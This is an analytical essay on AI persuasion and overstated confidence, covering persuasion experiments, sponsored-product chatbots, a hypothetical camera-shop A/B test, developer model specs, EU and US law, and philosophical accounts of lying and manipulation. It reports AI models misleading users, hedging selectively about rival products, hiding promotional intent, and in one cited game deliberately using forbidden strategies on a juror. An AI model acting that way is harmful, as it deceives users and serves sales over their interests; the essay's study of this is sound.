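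### Facts may persuade more than tone

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, is the largest comparison of these methods. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

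Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. To test prompting, the researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The most successful, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved them by 10.6 points. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than the basic one.

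The researchers tried two kinds of post-training. Fine-tuning open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment made no clear difference to persuasion. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and used it to pick each reply from at least 12 drafts. This made open models considerably more persuasive. The smallest, with eight billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

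Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks among drafts (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

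The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. An operator could get a more persuasive and less accurate chatbot just by accepting an update.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the gains came mainly from the number of checkable claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling one model to make up information increased its false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. Similarly, El and Zou's sales models became more misleading without always selling more.

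This suggests that tone persuades less than content does. The experiment by Wu and colleagues also suggests this, because detailed answers in plain wording changed beliefs most. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare the two directly, because none of the strategies they describe was about how sure the model sounded. The number of claims also leaves much of the reward model's effect unexplained. In the open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The reward model could have been selecting for anything in the text that changes minds, including confident wording.

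The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or roughly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

### Chatbots that sell

When making a purchase, unlike when forming a political opinion, a person often needs a fact that the seller is supposed to know. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 2,012 regular e-book readers as each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table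 shows how accurately people could name the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
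| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, without labels, model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference to the sponsored books' share, but adding a few lines to the system prompt more than doubled it. The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

The models used confidence selectively. A standard text-analysis program rated their descriptions of sponsored books 23 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than their descriptions of other books. Caveats and other dampening language were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of rival books when the models were told to persuade without hiding it and the sponsored books had no labels. Of the eleven tactics that Salvi and colleagues tracked, this hedging about rivals best predicted that people would choose a sponsored book.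 Superlatives didn't predict that choice, but the models used them for nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation to analyze. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these results are correlations.

Judging a chatbot by how often it hedges can miss ways it misleads people. A sales assistant could hedge often and still mislead people if it hedged only about products the shop didn't want to sell.

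Customers' reactions might not have exposed the promotion. People who chatted reported more satisfaction than those who searched, and were about as likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups the model had tried to persuade.

Operators can easily experiment with an assistant's tone. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test in which 282 users of a travel company's trip-planning service chatted with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The company randomly added one of two instructions to the assistant's prompt or left the prompt unchanged. One instruction asked for the enthusiasm of a "charming hotel concierge", with emojis, and the other asked for a neutral, expressionless tone. Nobody told the users they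 were in an experiment.

Jirpongopas and colleagues found that 15.1% of users subscribed with the enthusiastic assistant, 14.2% with the neutral one and 5.5% with no instruction about tone. Oddly, the two opposite tones did about equally well and both beat the default. Only 33 people subscribed in total, so the result could easily be a fluke, and clicks on the service's affiliate links were almost identical in all three groups. The study also varied enthusiasm rather than certainty, and a neutral assistant can state a guess with as little hedging as an enthusiastic one.

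Neither experiment varied assertiveness alone, so they can't tell an operator how many sales a missing "probably" is worth.

### Four cases

Whether an operator may make its chatbot more assertive depends on what information the model has and how the change affects customers. Four cases cover most of the possibilities.

- Case A: a bank asks for a crisp house style. The model drops "I think" and "I'd be happy to help", but still warns customers when a rate may change or when it can't confirm that they qualify for a loan.
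- Case B: a camera shop removes hedges from answers the model is sure of. If its internal confidence is 98% that a camera takes a certain memory card, it says so plainly.
- Case C: the shop removes hedges from answers the model doubts, in order to raise sales. The model's internal confidence that a lens fits the customer's camera is 60%, and it answers, "Yes, it fits."
- Case D: an A/B test produces the same answers as in case C, and nobody at the shop notices.

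Cases B and C can result from the same instruction. If the shop writes "Never say 'probably'", the model will drop the word both from answers it has 98% confidence in and from answers it has 60% confidence in. To get only case B, the shop would have to tell the model to express doubt when it is uncertain, and then check its wording against its internal confidence.

Case D can arise without bad intentions. Suppose the shop tests its old prompt against a new one that asks for "friendly, concise answers". Each prompt serves 10,000 customers who ask whether a product suits them, and the model always answers yes. It is right 95% of the time on 7,000 of the questions and half the time on the other 3,000. It hedges on those 3,000 only with the old prompt. If 10% of customers buy after a plain answer and 6% after a hedged one, the results are as follows:

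| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sales after answers the model is sure of | 700 | 700 |
| Sales after answers the model doubts | 180 | 300 |
| Total sales | 880 | 1,000 |
| Sales based on a wrong answer | 125 | 185 |

The shop sees sales rise 14% and keeps the new prompt. All 120 extra sales come from questions where the model was guessing, and half of those sales are to customers who got a wrong answer.

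Waiting for returns might not change the decision. If every customer with an unsuitable product sends it back, the new prompt still produces 815 completed sales, compared with 755 for the old one. It would be less profitable only if each return cost the shop more than a good sale earned. Returns also don't measure the trouble caused to customers, some of whom will keep a lens that doesn't fit rather than bother sending it back.

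### What the developers' own rules allow

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 29, 2026 edition organizes the rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

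Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. "Developer" here means the operator, the company building a product with OpenAI's model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that neither operators nor users can override rules at the top two levels. The other rules are mostly defaults.

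Expressing uncertainty has ranked low in this order. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 Spec and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline. An operator's instruction outranks a guideline, so a shop could have told the model to stop hedging. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the latest edition with its predecessor and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. He describes guidelines as weak defaults that a model can set aside without being told to. If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, even a request for a brisk tone might stop the model from doing it.

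Other parts of the Spec also support keeping real doubts in a model's answers. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's errors. The latest edition drops most of the detailed style rules, and style should now depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). But it still includes truthfulness about uncertainty under one of its five values. OpenAI also warns in the new text against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and says the same approach should apply to operators' instructions.

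Cases A and B are therefore unproblematic, since they change the model's style and leave its doubts intact. Case C conflicts with honesty, but the order of authority makes it less clear that the model would refuse. In case D, nobody instructs the model to hide anything, so it has nothing to refuse. According to KIberblick, OpenAI admits that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An A/B test that rewards sales can select prompts under which a model falls short of the Spec and sells more, even if nobody is looking for such prompts.

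OpenAI also adjusts its models' tone. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", according to its release notes. Removing unnecessary caveats is case B, and cutting overly declarative phrasing could make answers less assertive. But the notes include no figures on whether the model kept its warnings on doubtful answers, which are needed to rule out case D.

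Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models. Its standard of honesty includes being calibrated, non-deceptive and non-manipulative, according to the list in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. One reason for this standard is that people will need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. Operators can adjust and restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the users it serves.

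The constitution treats calibration as part of honesty, so a bank can ask Claude for shorter sentences without asking it to be less honest. Stating a 60% guess as a fact to make a sale would violate both the calibration standard and the limit on operators. But like OpenAI's rules, these rules would not stop case D unless training had made Claude keep expressing its doubts under every prompt the shop tried.

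### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). The ban has applied since February 2, 2025 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Prohibited AI practices*). It covers both putting an AI system on the market and using one, so a shop can violate it as well as the developer. Based on summaries by Inside Privacy (*European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*) and the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a violation has three elements.

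1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have made.
3. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

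National authorities enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Cases A and B don't involve the first element, because the customer gets an accurate impression of how sure the model is. Case C plausibly involves the first two, because the model presents a guess as a fact and some customers buy a lens they would otherwise have checked or not bought. But a lens that doesn't fit is rarely a significant harm, particularly if the customer can return it. The harm could be significant if a lender's chatbot stated flatly that a mortgage had no early-repayment charge when it was only 60% sure, because a customer who relied on that could lose thousands of euros.

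The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Their examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include AI companions designed to be more engaging without manipulative or deceptive practices. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, personalized advertising isn't inherently manipulative as long as it complies with Article 5 and with data-protection and consumer law.

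Case D depends on whether the ban requires intent, and lawyers read the guidelines differently. According to DLA Piper, nobody needs to have intended to deceive, as long as the system uses the techniques. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring that the provider or the company using the system intended significant harm, if the techniques are purposefully manipulative. On that reading, an unnoticed result of an A/B test would be legal however much harm it caused.

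The Act's wording favors the broader reading, at least on the second and third elements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban also covers cases where distorted behavior is only an effect of the system and nobody intended it. "Reasonably likely" also describes a risk, not a purpose. The word "purposefully" in the first element is harder to reconcile with the broader reading. If a prompt was selected by A/B test for its sales figures and nobody asked why those figures were better, it is hard to say whose purpose the selection served. A court could decide that the shop's choice to select for sales was purposeful enough, or it could find that "purposefully" applies only to manipulation and that the technique was deceptive.

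### Consumer law

Ordinary consumer law constrains the camera shop more, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading consumers about things like a product's main characteristics, if this is likely to make an average consumer buy something they wouldn't otherwise have bought. A seller can mislead by giving false information, presenting true information deceptively, or leaving out important information.

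A wrong "Yes, it fits" is false information about a main characteristic, even if the shop believed it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so he canceled too late and had to pay for longer. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was unintentional and affected only one person. That reasoning covers case D, since an employee's honest mistake on the phone is hard to distinguish from a chatbot's.

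It also covers some answers in case B. If the model is 98% sure and wrong, the customer has still received a false statement. A model with honest overconfidence will produce many of these, and the shop can't excuse them by showing that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, because consumer law is about what the customer was told and whether it was true.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it against most businesses, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Bank regulators apply the same prohibition to banks, but they have no grounds to object to case A as long as the real warnings stay in.

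American law can also apply to confident guesses that happen to be right. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company that makes an objective claim about a product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim, and it must have that basis beforehand. A model's 60% guess is hardly a reasonable basis for "Yes, it fits." The shop in case C could therefore be acting deceptively even toward customers whose lenses fit. "It probably fits, but check the mount" is a weaker claim, which the same evidence might support. EU authorities can reach a similar result by requiring a seller to prove its factual claims and treating them as inaccurate if it can't.

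Vague praise such as "You'll love this lens" is harder to challenge because it makes no factual claim that anyone could check, and American law generally tolerates such puffery. Selective hedging about rival products is also difficult to prove, because each caveat may be true and the shop deceives by leaving out similar caveats about the product it promotes. When a shop takes money to promote a product, the law in both places relies heavily on disclosure. But most of the book buyers studied by Salvi and colleagues chose a sponsored title even when the screen showed a warning and labels, so a shop could comply with a disclosure rule and keep nearly all of the promotion's effect.

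Enforcement is difficult in cases C and D because a customer whose lens doesn't fit can tell that the chatbot was wrong, but not that it was guessing. The best evidence would come from using the shop's records to compare how often the chatbot hedged under each prompt with how often its answers were right. In case D, the shop already has the conversations needed for this comparison, but it has looked only at sales.

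## When overstated confidence is manipulation

Consumer law protects the customer whose lens doesn't fit, but it's less obvious how the camera shop has wronged a customer whose lens does. If the model's internal confidence is well calibrated and it answers "Yes, it fits" at 60% confidence, the answer is true for six customers in ten. Those six heard a true answer, but one stated more firmly than the model's confidence supported.

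### Lying and misleading

On the usual definition, people lie when they assert something they believe to be false, but this doesn't settle cases where the speaker is unsure. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili puts belief on a scale from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it's true), and argues that people lie when they assert something they consider more likely false than true. He rejects a stricter rule, under which the speaker must think the claim "probably" false, because it would excuse someone who was only 60% sure that it was false. He also rejects a looser rule, under which anyone who asserts a claim without believing it is lying, because it would include people who have no opinion on whether what they say is true.

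By Marsili's test, "Yes, it fits" is a lie at 40% confidence but not at 60%. At 60%, the speaker thinks the answer is probably true, but it's still misleading because it overstates how sure they are. A model's internal confidence isn't necessarily a belief, but the same test would apply to an employee with the same information.

Suppose a speaker is 75% sure that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. "Certainly Iraq has them" overstates the speaker's confidence by 25 percentage points, and "Perhaps Iraq has them" understates it by the same amount if "perhaps" means 50%. Yet people judge the overstatement more harshly. Marsili argues that this is because such words also determine how far the speaker vouches for the claim. Someone who says "certainly" gives a stronger guarantee, so saying it without being certain is worse. "Perhaps" can weaken the guarantee so much that the sentence is only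 a guess.

Krauss (2017) argues that lying is wrong because of the risk it imposes on the listener's beliefs. For him, an assertion can be a lie only if the speaker expects it to make a trusting listener's confidence less accurate, judged against the speaker's own confidence. In his example, a speaker who is 51% sure of a claim asserts it, raising the listener's confidence from 50% to 80%. The speaker thinks the claim is more likely true than not, but has moved the listener from one point away from the speaker's estimate to 29 points away.

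In the camera shop, suppose a customer starts at 50% confidence and "Yes, it fits" raises that to 95%. By the same reasoning, if the model's own estimate is below 72.5%, the midpoint, the answer moves the customer further from that estimate. If the estimate is 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 35, which meets Krauss's requirement for a lie. If it is 98%, the gap shrinks from 48 points to 3.

In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili objects that Krauss's requirement misses some obvious lies. Someone who knowingly repeats a falsehood to a listener already certain of it is lying, even though the listener's belief can't get any worse. Marsili argues that lying is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity. He keeps Krauss's idea for a different purpose, to argue that attempts to deceive are also wrong in proportion to the damage they can be expected to do to the listener's beliefs.

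This division suits overstated confidence. A confident answer misleads the camera shop's customer almost as much when the shop is 51% sure of it as when it is 49% sure, although only the second is a lie. A shop could therefore avoid lying and still cause most of the harm.

The computer simulations in *Lying more or less* suggest that partial lies damage a rational agent's beliefs more in the long term than outright lies do. The agent tries to work out how biased a coin is, both by watching the tosses and by listening to someone's misleading predictions. Partial lies may do more damage because an outright liar is easier to catch and discount, much as advisers seem to lose credibility only when their overconfidence is flagrant. Researchers would still have to test whether the finding holds for people.

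Speakers can also deceive by making someone less sure. In one of Marsili's examples, a thief gives a lottery winner the wrong address for claiming the prize. The thief doesn't expect the winner to believe it, only to go and check, leaving the ticket unguarded. The sales chatbots that added caveats mainly to descriptions of rival books had a similar effect. They only needed to make a rival book's merits seem doubtful, not to convince anyone that the book was bad.

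### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is and says whatever makes the right impression. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces bullshit in this sense, because it rewards a model for seeming reliable and not for having evidence. He calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter", since nobody has to intend it.

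DeVilling's argument depends on the premise that training rewards confidence regardless of truth. He argues for this conceptually, without new experiments, and his examples give it limited support. In one, a coding assistant writes code for a Python library called FastJSON, which he treats as a fabrication. But the user had described the library as hypothetical, so the user arguably wanted plausible invented code. The assistant's added claim that the library is faster than the standard one is harder to excuse. In another example, a chatbot states the exact time in Tokyo, then admits when challenged that it has no way of knowing. The chatbot's confidence was clearly unsupported, but a single conversation can't show what training rewarded.

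The experiments on voters, judges and reward models support a narrower premise. Correct answers generally did better than wrong ones, but hedging a wrong answer helped it little or not at all, and the reward models usually scored it lower when it was hedged.

Frankfurt's term therefore fits a model's tone better than the content of its answers. Training on such judgements rewards a model for choosing Nouakchott over Nouadhibou, but does little to reward it for sounding less sure when it is guessing. If it would use the same wording at 55% confidence as at 99%, it is bullshitting about how sure it is, even though it has picked the answer it rates most likely. When simulated customers couldn't check a shop assistant's claims, training also made the content depend less on the evidence, which is closer to what DeVilling describes.

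### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is about how someone influences another person's decision, unlike lying and bullshit, which are about how a speaker's words relate to their beliefs. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they don't agree on a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Four of the accounts it covers are useful for judging whether confident wording is manipulative.

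*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. Users can see a chatbot's confident tone but not the doubt behind it, and the weakness would be the confidence heuristic, the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

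The main counterexample is the open guilt trip. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows the case of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. This looks manipulative even if she knows what he's doing. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence, because people who notice an influence can take it into account when they decide.

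Klenk answers with the example of an online marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. He also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, victims could end it by being more alert, which puts the burden on the wrong people. This objection is weaker than it looks because Susser and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful manipulation, so a shop whose customers saw through its chatbot would still have tried to manipulate them.

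A different approach treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. The ideals that count are the influencer's own, so a salesperson isn't manipulating customers by telling them something false that he believes. The usual counterexample is pressure, as when a teenager nags for a phone until the parents give in, without tricking them into any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle has since replied that pressure also works by inducing a mistake, because people who give in act against their own better judgement. Other philosophers accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure.

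Overstated confidence isn't pressure, so that dispute matters little here. A more relevant difficulty is that Noggle's ideal was for beliefs to be true. A model that says "Yes, it fits" when it is 60% confident gives most customers a true belief. The trickery account can explain what is wrong with that answer only if the ideal also requires people to be no surer than the evidence warrants.

Klenk's own account replaces hiddenness with carelessness, which he later renamed indifference. Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan meticulously. On this account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. For example, a seller manipulates a buyer by using a pitch that the seller would have used even if it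 gave the buyer no reason to buy. Frankfurt's bullshitter is similarly indifferent to whether a statement is true.

The main objection to Klenk's account is that it counts too many people as manipulators. Parents often choose whatever gets a small child into bed, and officials who design helpful nudges may choose one because it works, even if it doesn't explain the reasons for the choice. Klenk accepts that both are manipulating, but he uses the word without implying blame and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it means that calling a chatbot manipulative in his sense doesn't show that anyone has done wrong.

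On the fourth account, manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. If bypassing reason means influencing someone without any deliberation on their part, it covers hardly any everyday manipulation, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip is still deliberating. Subliminal messages would qualify, if they worked as people imagine. A looser definition that included any influence that isn't rational would cover graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to an interview. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that manipulation makes a person's reasoning go wrong. In Renzo's version, the manipulator deliberately exploits people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly.

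This last version describes confident wording well. A customer who hears "Yes, it fits" may reason sensibly that a camera shop would know, and go wrong only because the wording was misleading. But the account also needs to specify whether good reasons depend on the facts or on the evidence available at the time. If the lens does fit, the customer had a good reason to buy it given the facts, but a good reason to check first given the evidence.

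### How the accounts judge the four cases

In case A, a bank gives its chatbot a crisp style but keeps the warnings. In case B, the camera shop plainly states what the model is almost sure of. In case C, it states guesses just as plainly to raise sales. In case D, an A/B test produces the same wording as in case C without anyone noticing. The table shows which cases count as manipulation.

| Account | A | B | C | D |
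|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | No, since nobody intended it |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | No | No | Yes | No, since nobody tried to mislead |
| Indifference to reasons | No | Depends on why the shop chose the wording | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | No | No | No |
| Subverting reason | No | No | Yes | Only if it needn't be deliberate |

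Case A passes on every account because customers still learn about every doubt that should affect their decision. This holds even if they prefer the new style and it makes them more willing to take out a loan.

Case C counts as manipulation under every test except strict bypassing. Guilt trips and most other familiar forms of manipulation wouldn't count under that test either, so the exception does little to show that the shop isn't manipulative.

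Case B is harder than it first appears. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria may be manipulating its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level, even though this benefits them, because the placement works outside their awareness and exploits a bias. Someone could say the same of a shop that uses plain wording because plain wording sells. But the shop's wording gives customers accurate information, since they take it as a sign that the shop is sure, and the shop has good grounds to be.

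On Klenk's account, whether the shop is manipulating customers also depends on why it chose the wording. If it told its chatbot to speak plainly when the model was sure, it chose wording that shows customers how good their reasons are. If it simply banned the word "probably", the chatbot would have worded a guess the same way, and by Klenk's test the shop would be manipulating even the customers who got accurate answers. An auditor couldn't tell from the case B conversations alone which instruction the shop gave, and would need to see the instructions or the answers to harder questions.

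These accounts also help explain what the shop did to a customer whose lens fits. That customer wasn't harmed, so the complaint can't rest on harm alone. A common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, people's ability to make their own decisions. The shop took a 40% risk on the customer's behalf without letting the customer decide.

The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulation is often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. But making your own choice is less valuable when your information is bad. A photographer who needs a lens for a wedding on Saturday might accept a 2% risk that it won't fit but refuse a 40% risk. If the model just says the lens will fit, the photographer can't tell which risk they are taking.

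### Manipulation without intent

The accounts disagree about Case D because it has the effect of manipulation without any plan to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an almost identical example, an algorithm that tests versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever leads to more purchases or votes. The algorithm might select influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

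One response is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that it does, so an algorithm without intent isn't manipulating anyone. Some philosophers look for a middle position, such as that technology can manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the designer is at fault for not taking enough care.

The philosopher Marcia Baron supports a weaker requirement for people, too. On her view, someone can manipulate just by aiming to get their way, even unknowingly, and being reckless about how they do it. The shop in case D aims to sell. Whether it's reckless depends on what it could have known, and it could have found the source of the extra sales in its own records. If an employee does check and the shop keeps the prompt anyway, case D becomes case C.

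*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or foreseeable effects. Foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intent, as the paper acknowledges. But it's the most useful of these for case D, because an operator who selects prompts by sales can foresee that some prompts will increase sales by making the model hide doubt.

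Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider whether the system itself could be the manipulator. They describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, without settling on a single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by diagramming causes and effects. With confident wording, the model's choice of words affects the user's belief, the belief affects whether the user clicks thumbs-up, and the click affects the reward. Because the wording affects the reward by changing the user's belief, the model has an incentive to change that belief.

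A definition of manipulation based on incentives would be too broad, although it would let a developer examine a reward without having to decide whether a model has intentions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. If its reward depends on how much students learn, it has an incentive to change their beliefs, which is its purpose. LACIE, the training method that rewards a model when a listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, also creates an incentive to influence beliefs, and that incentive can make the model more honest.

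Requiring covertness and harm would exclude these examples, but Carroll and colleagues think the definition would still be too broad. A system trying out random actions during training might once do something covert and harmful that happened to earn a high reward. It would seem odd to call that manipulation. Manipulation can also occur without incentives, since a model can copy manipulative language from its training text without being rewarded for it.

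The objection that the confident wording was an accident is weak in case D, because the shop tested that wording on 10,000 customers and kept it for its results.

Carroll and colleagues would say that a system has intent if its behavior can be understood as reasoning or planning about how to reach some objective. They don't mean that the system is conscious, and they insist that designers remain responsible for it. One definition they discuss requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. The shop's chatbot could have hedged, so it had an alternative. But it may never learn whether the customer bought the lens, and it needn't foresee anything to repeat a style that its prompt or training made more likely.

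Another proposed test is whether a system would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. A finished model might keep leaving out hedges even if hedged answers began to sell better. Training would respond, as it did when AI judges preferred hedged descriptions of images and the model trained on their choices began to hedge more than twice as often. The A/B test would respond too, because the shop would have kept the old prompt if hedged answers had sold better. In both cases, a company runs the process that adapts the wording to people's reactions, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible, whatever we decide about the model.

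Some models themselves seem to meet the tests for intent. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom game, some trained prosecutors identified the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them on the juror, which looks more like planning than an accident of style.

The dispute has legal consequences because the AI Act's ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend identifying these techniques by incentives, intent and covertness, partly because intent separates deliberate from incidental manipulation. Under that approach, the chatbot in case D might escape the ban unless a court attributed the shop's aims to it.

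We may not need to settle the definition of manipulation to answer the ethical question. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, then asking whether that feature is a problem. In case D, customers become more confident than the shop's information warrants, and some buy a lens for that reason. That gives the shop a reason to change the prompt even if nobody has manipulated anyone.

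### The case for speaking confidently

A chatbot can also hedge too much. Baron describes manipulativeness as an excess, a tendency to influence people too much or in the wrong way. The opposite fault is holding back when advice would help, such as letting a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop them. A chatbot that is 98% sure two medicines are dangerous together, but says only that they "may possibly interact", has something like this fault. The user might ignore the warning partly because it was hedged.

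Needless hedging also gives people a false impression. Suppose a customer is 90% sure that a memory card fits a camera, and the model's internal confidence is 98%. If the model says "maybe" and the customer's confidence drops to 60%, the gap between them grows from 8 points to 38. By Krauss's measure, this "maybe" does more damage than a flat "Yes, it fits" from a model that is 60% confident. Marsili points out that people tend to excuse understatement as caution, but that excuse is weak when the understatement harms the listener.

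DeVilling also treats excessive doubt as a fault. He proposes dividing the confidence an answer expresses by the strength of the evidence for it. A ratio well above 1 indicates overstatement, and one well below 1 indicates unnecessary doubt. For example, he suggests stating answers plainly above 90% confidence, adding a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and leading with the doubt below 60%. He acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure the strength of the evidence, so the ratio is more useful as a principle than as a score.

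A broader defense is that no style is neutral. Supporters of nudges often argue this way. A surgeon can give an operation's 90% survival rate, its 10% fatality rate, or both in some order, and the choice will affect some patients. Similarly, a developer has to give a chatbot some tone. If every tone influences people, it may seem unfair to object to a confident one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument about nudges with the story of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for an interview. Likewise, even if some influence is unavoidable, not every deliberate use of it is acceptable.

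Confident wording also differs from the surgeon's choice between "90% survival" and "10% fatality," which are equally accurate. When a model is 60% sure, "It probably fits" is more accurate than "It fits." The argument that no style is neutral therefore supports the bank's freedom to choose between a crisp style and a chatty one in case A, but it doesn't justify the camera shop's choice in case C.

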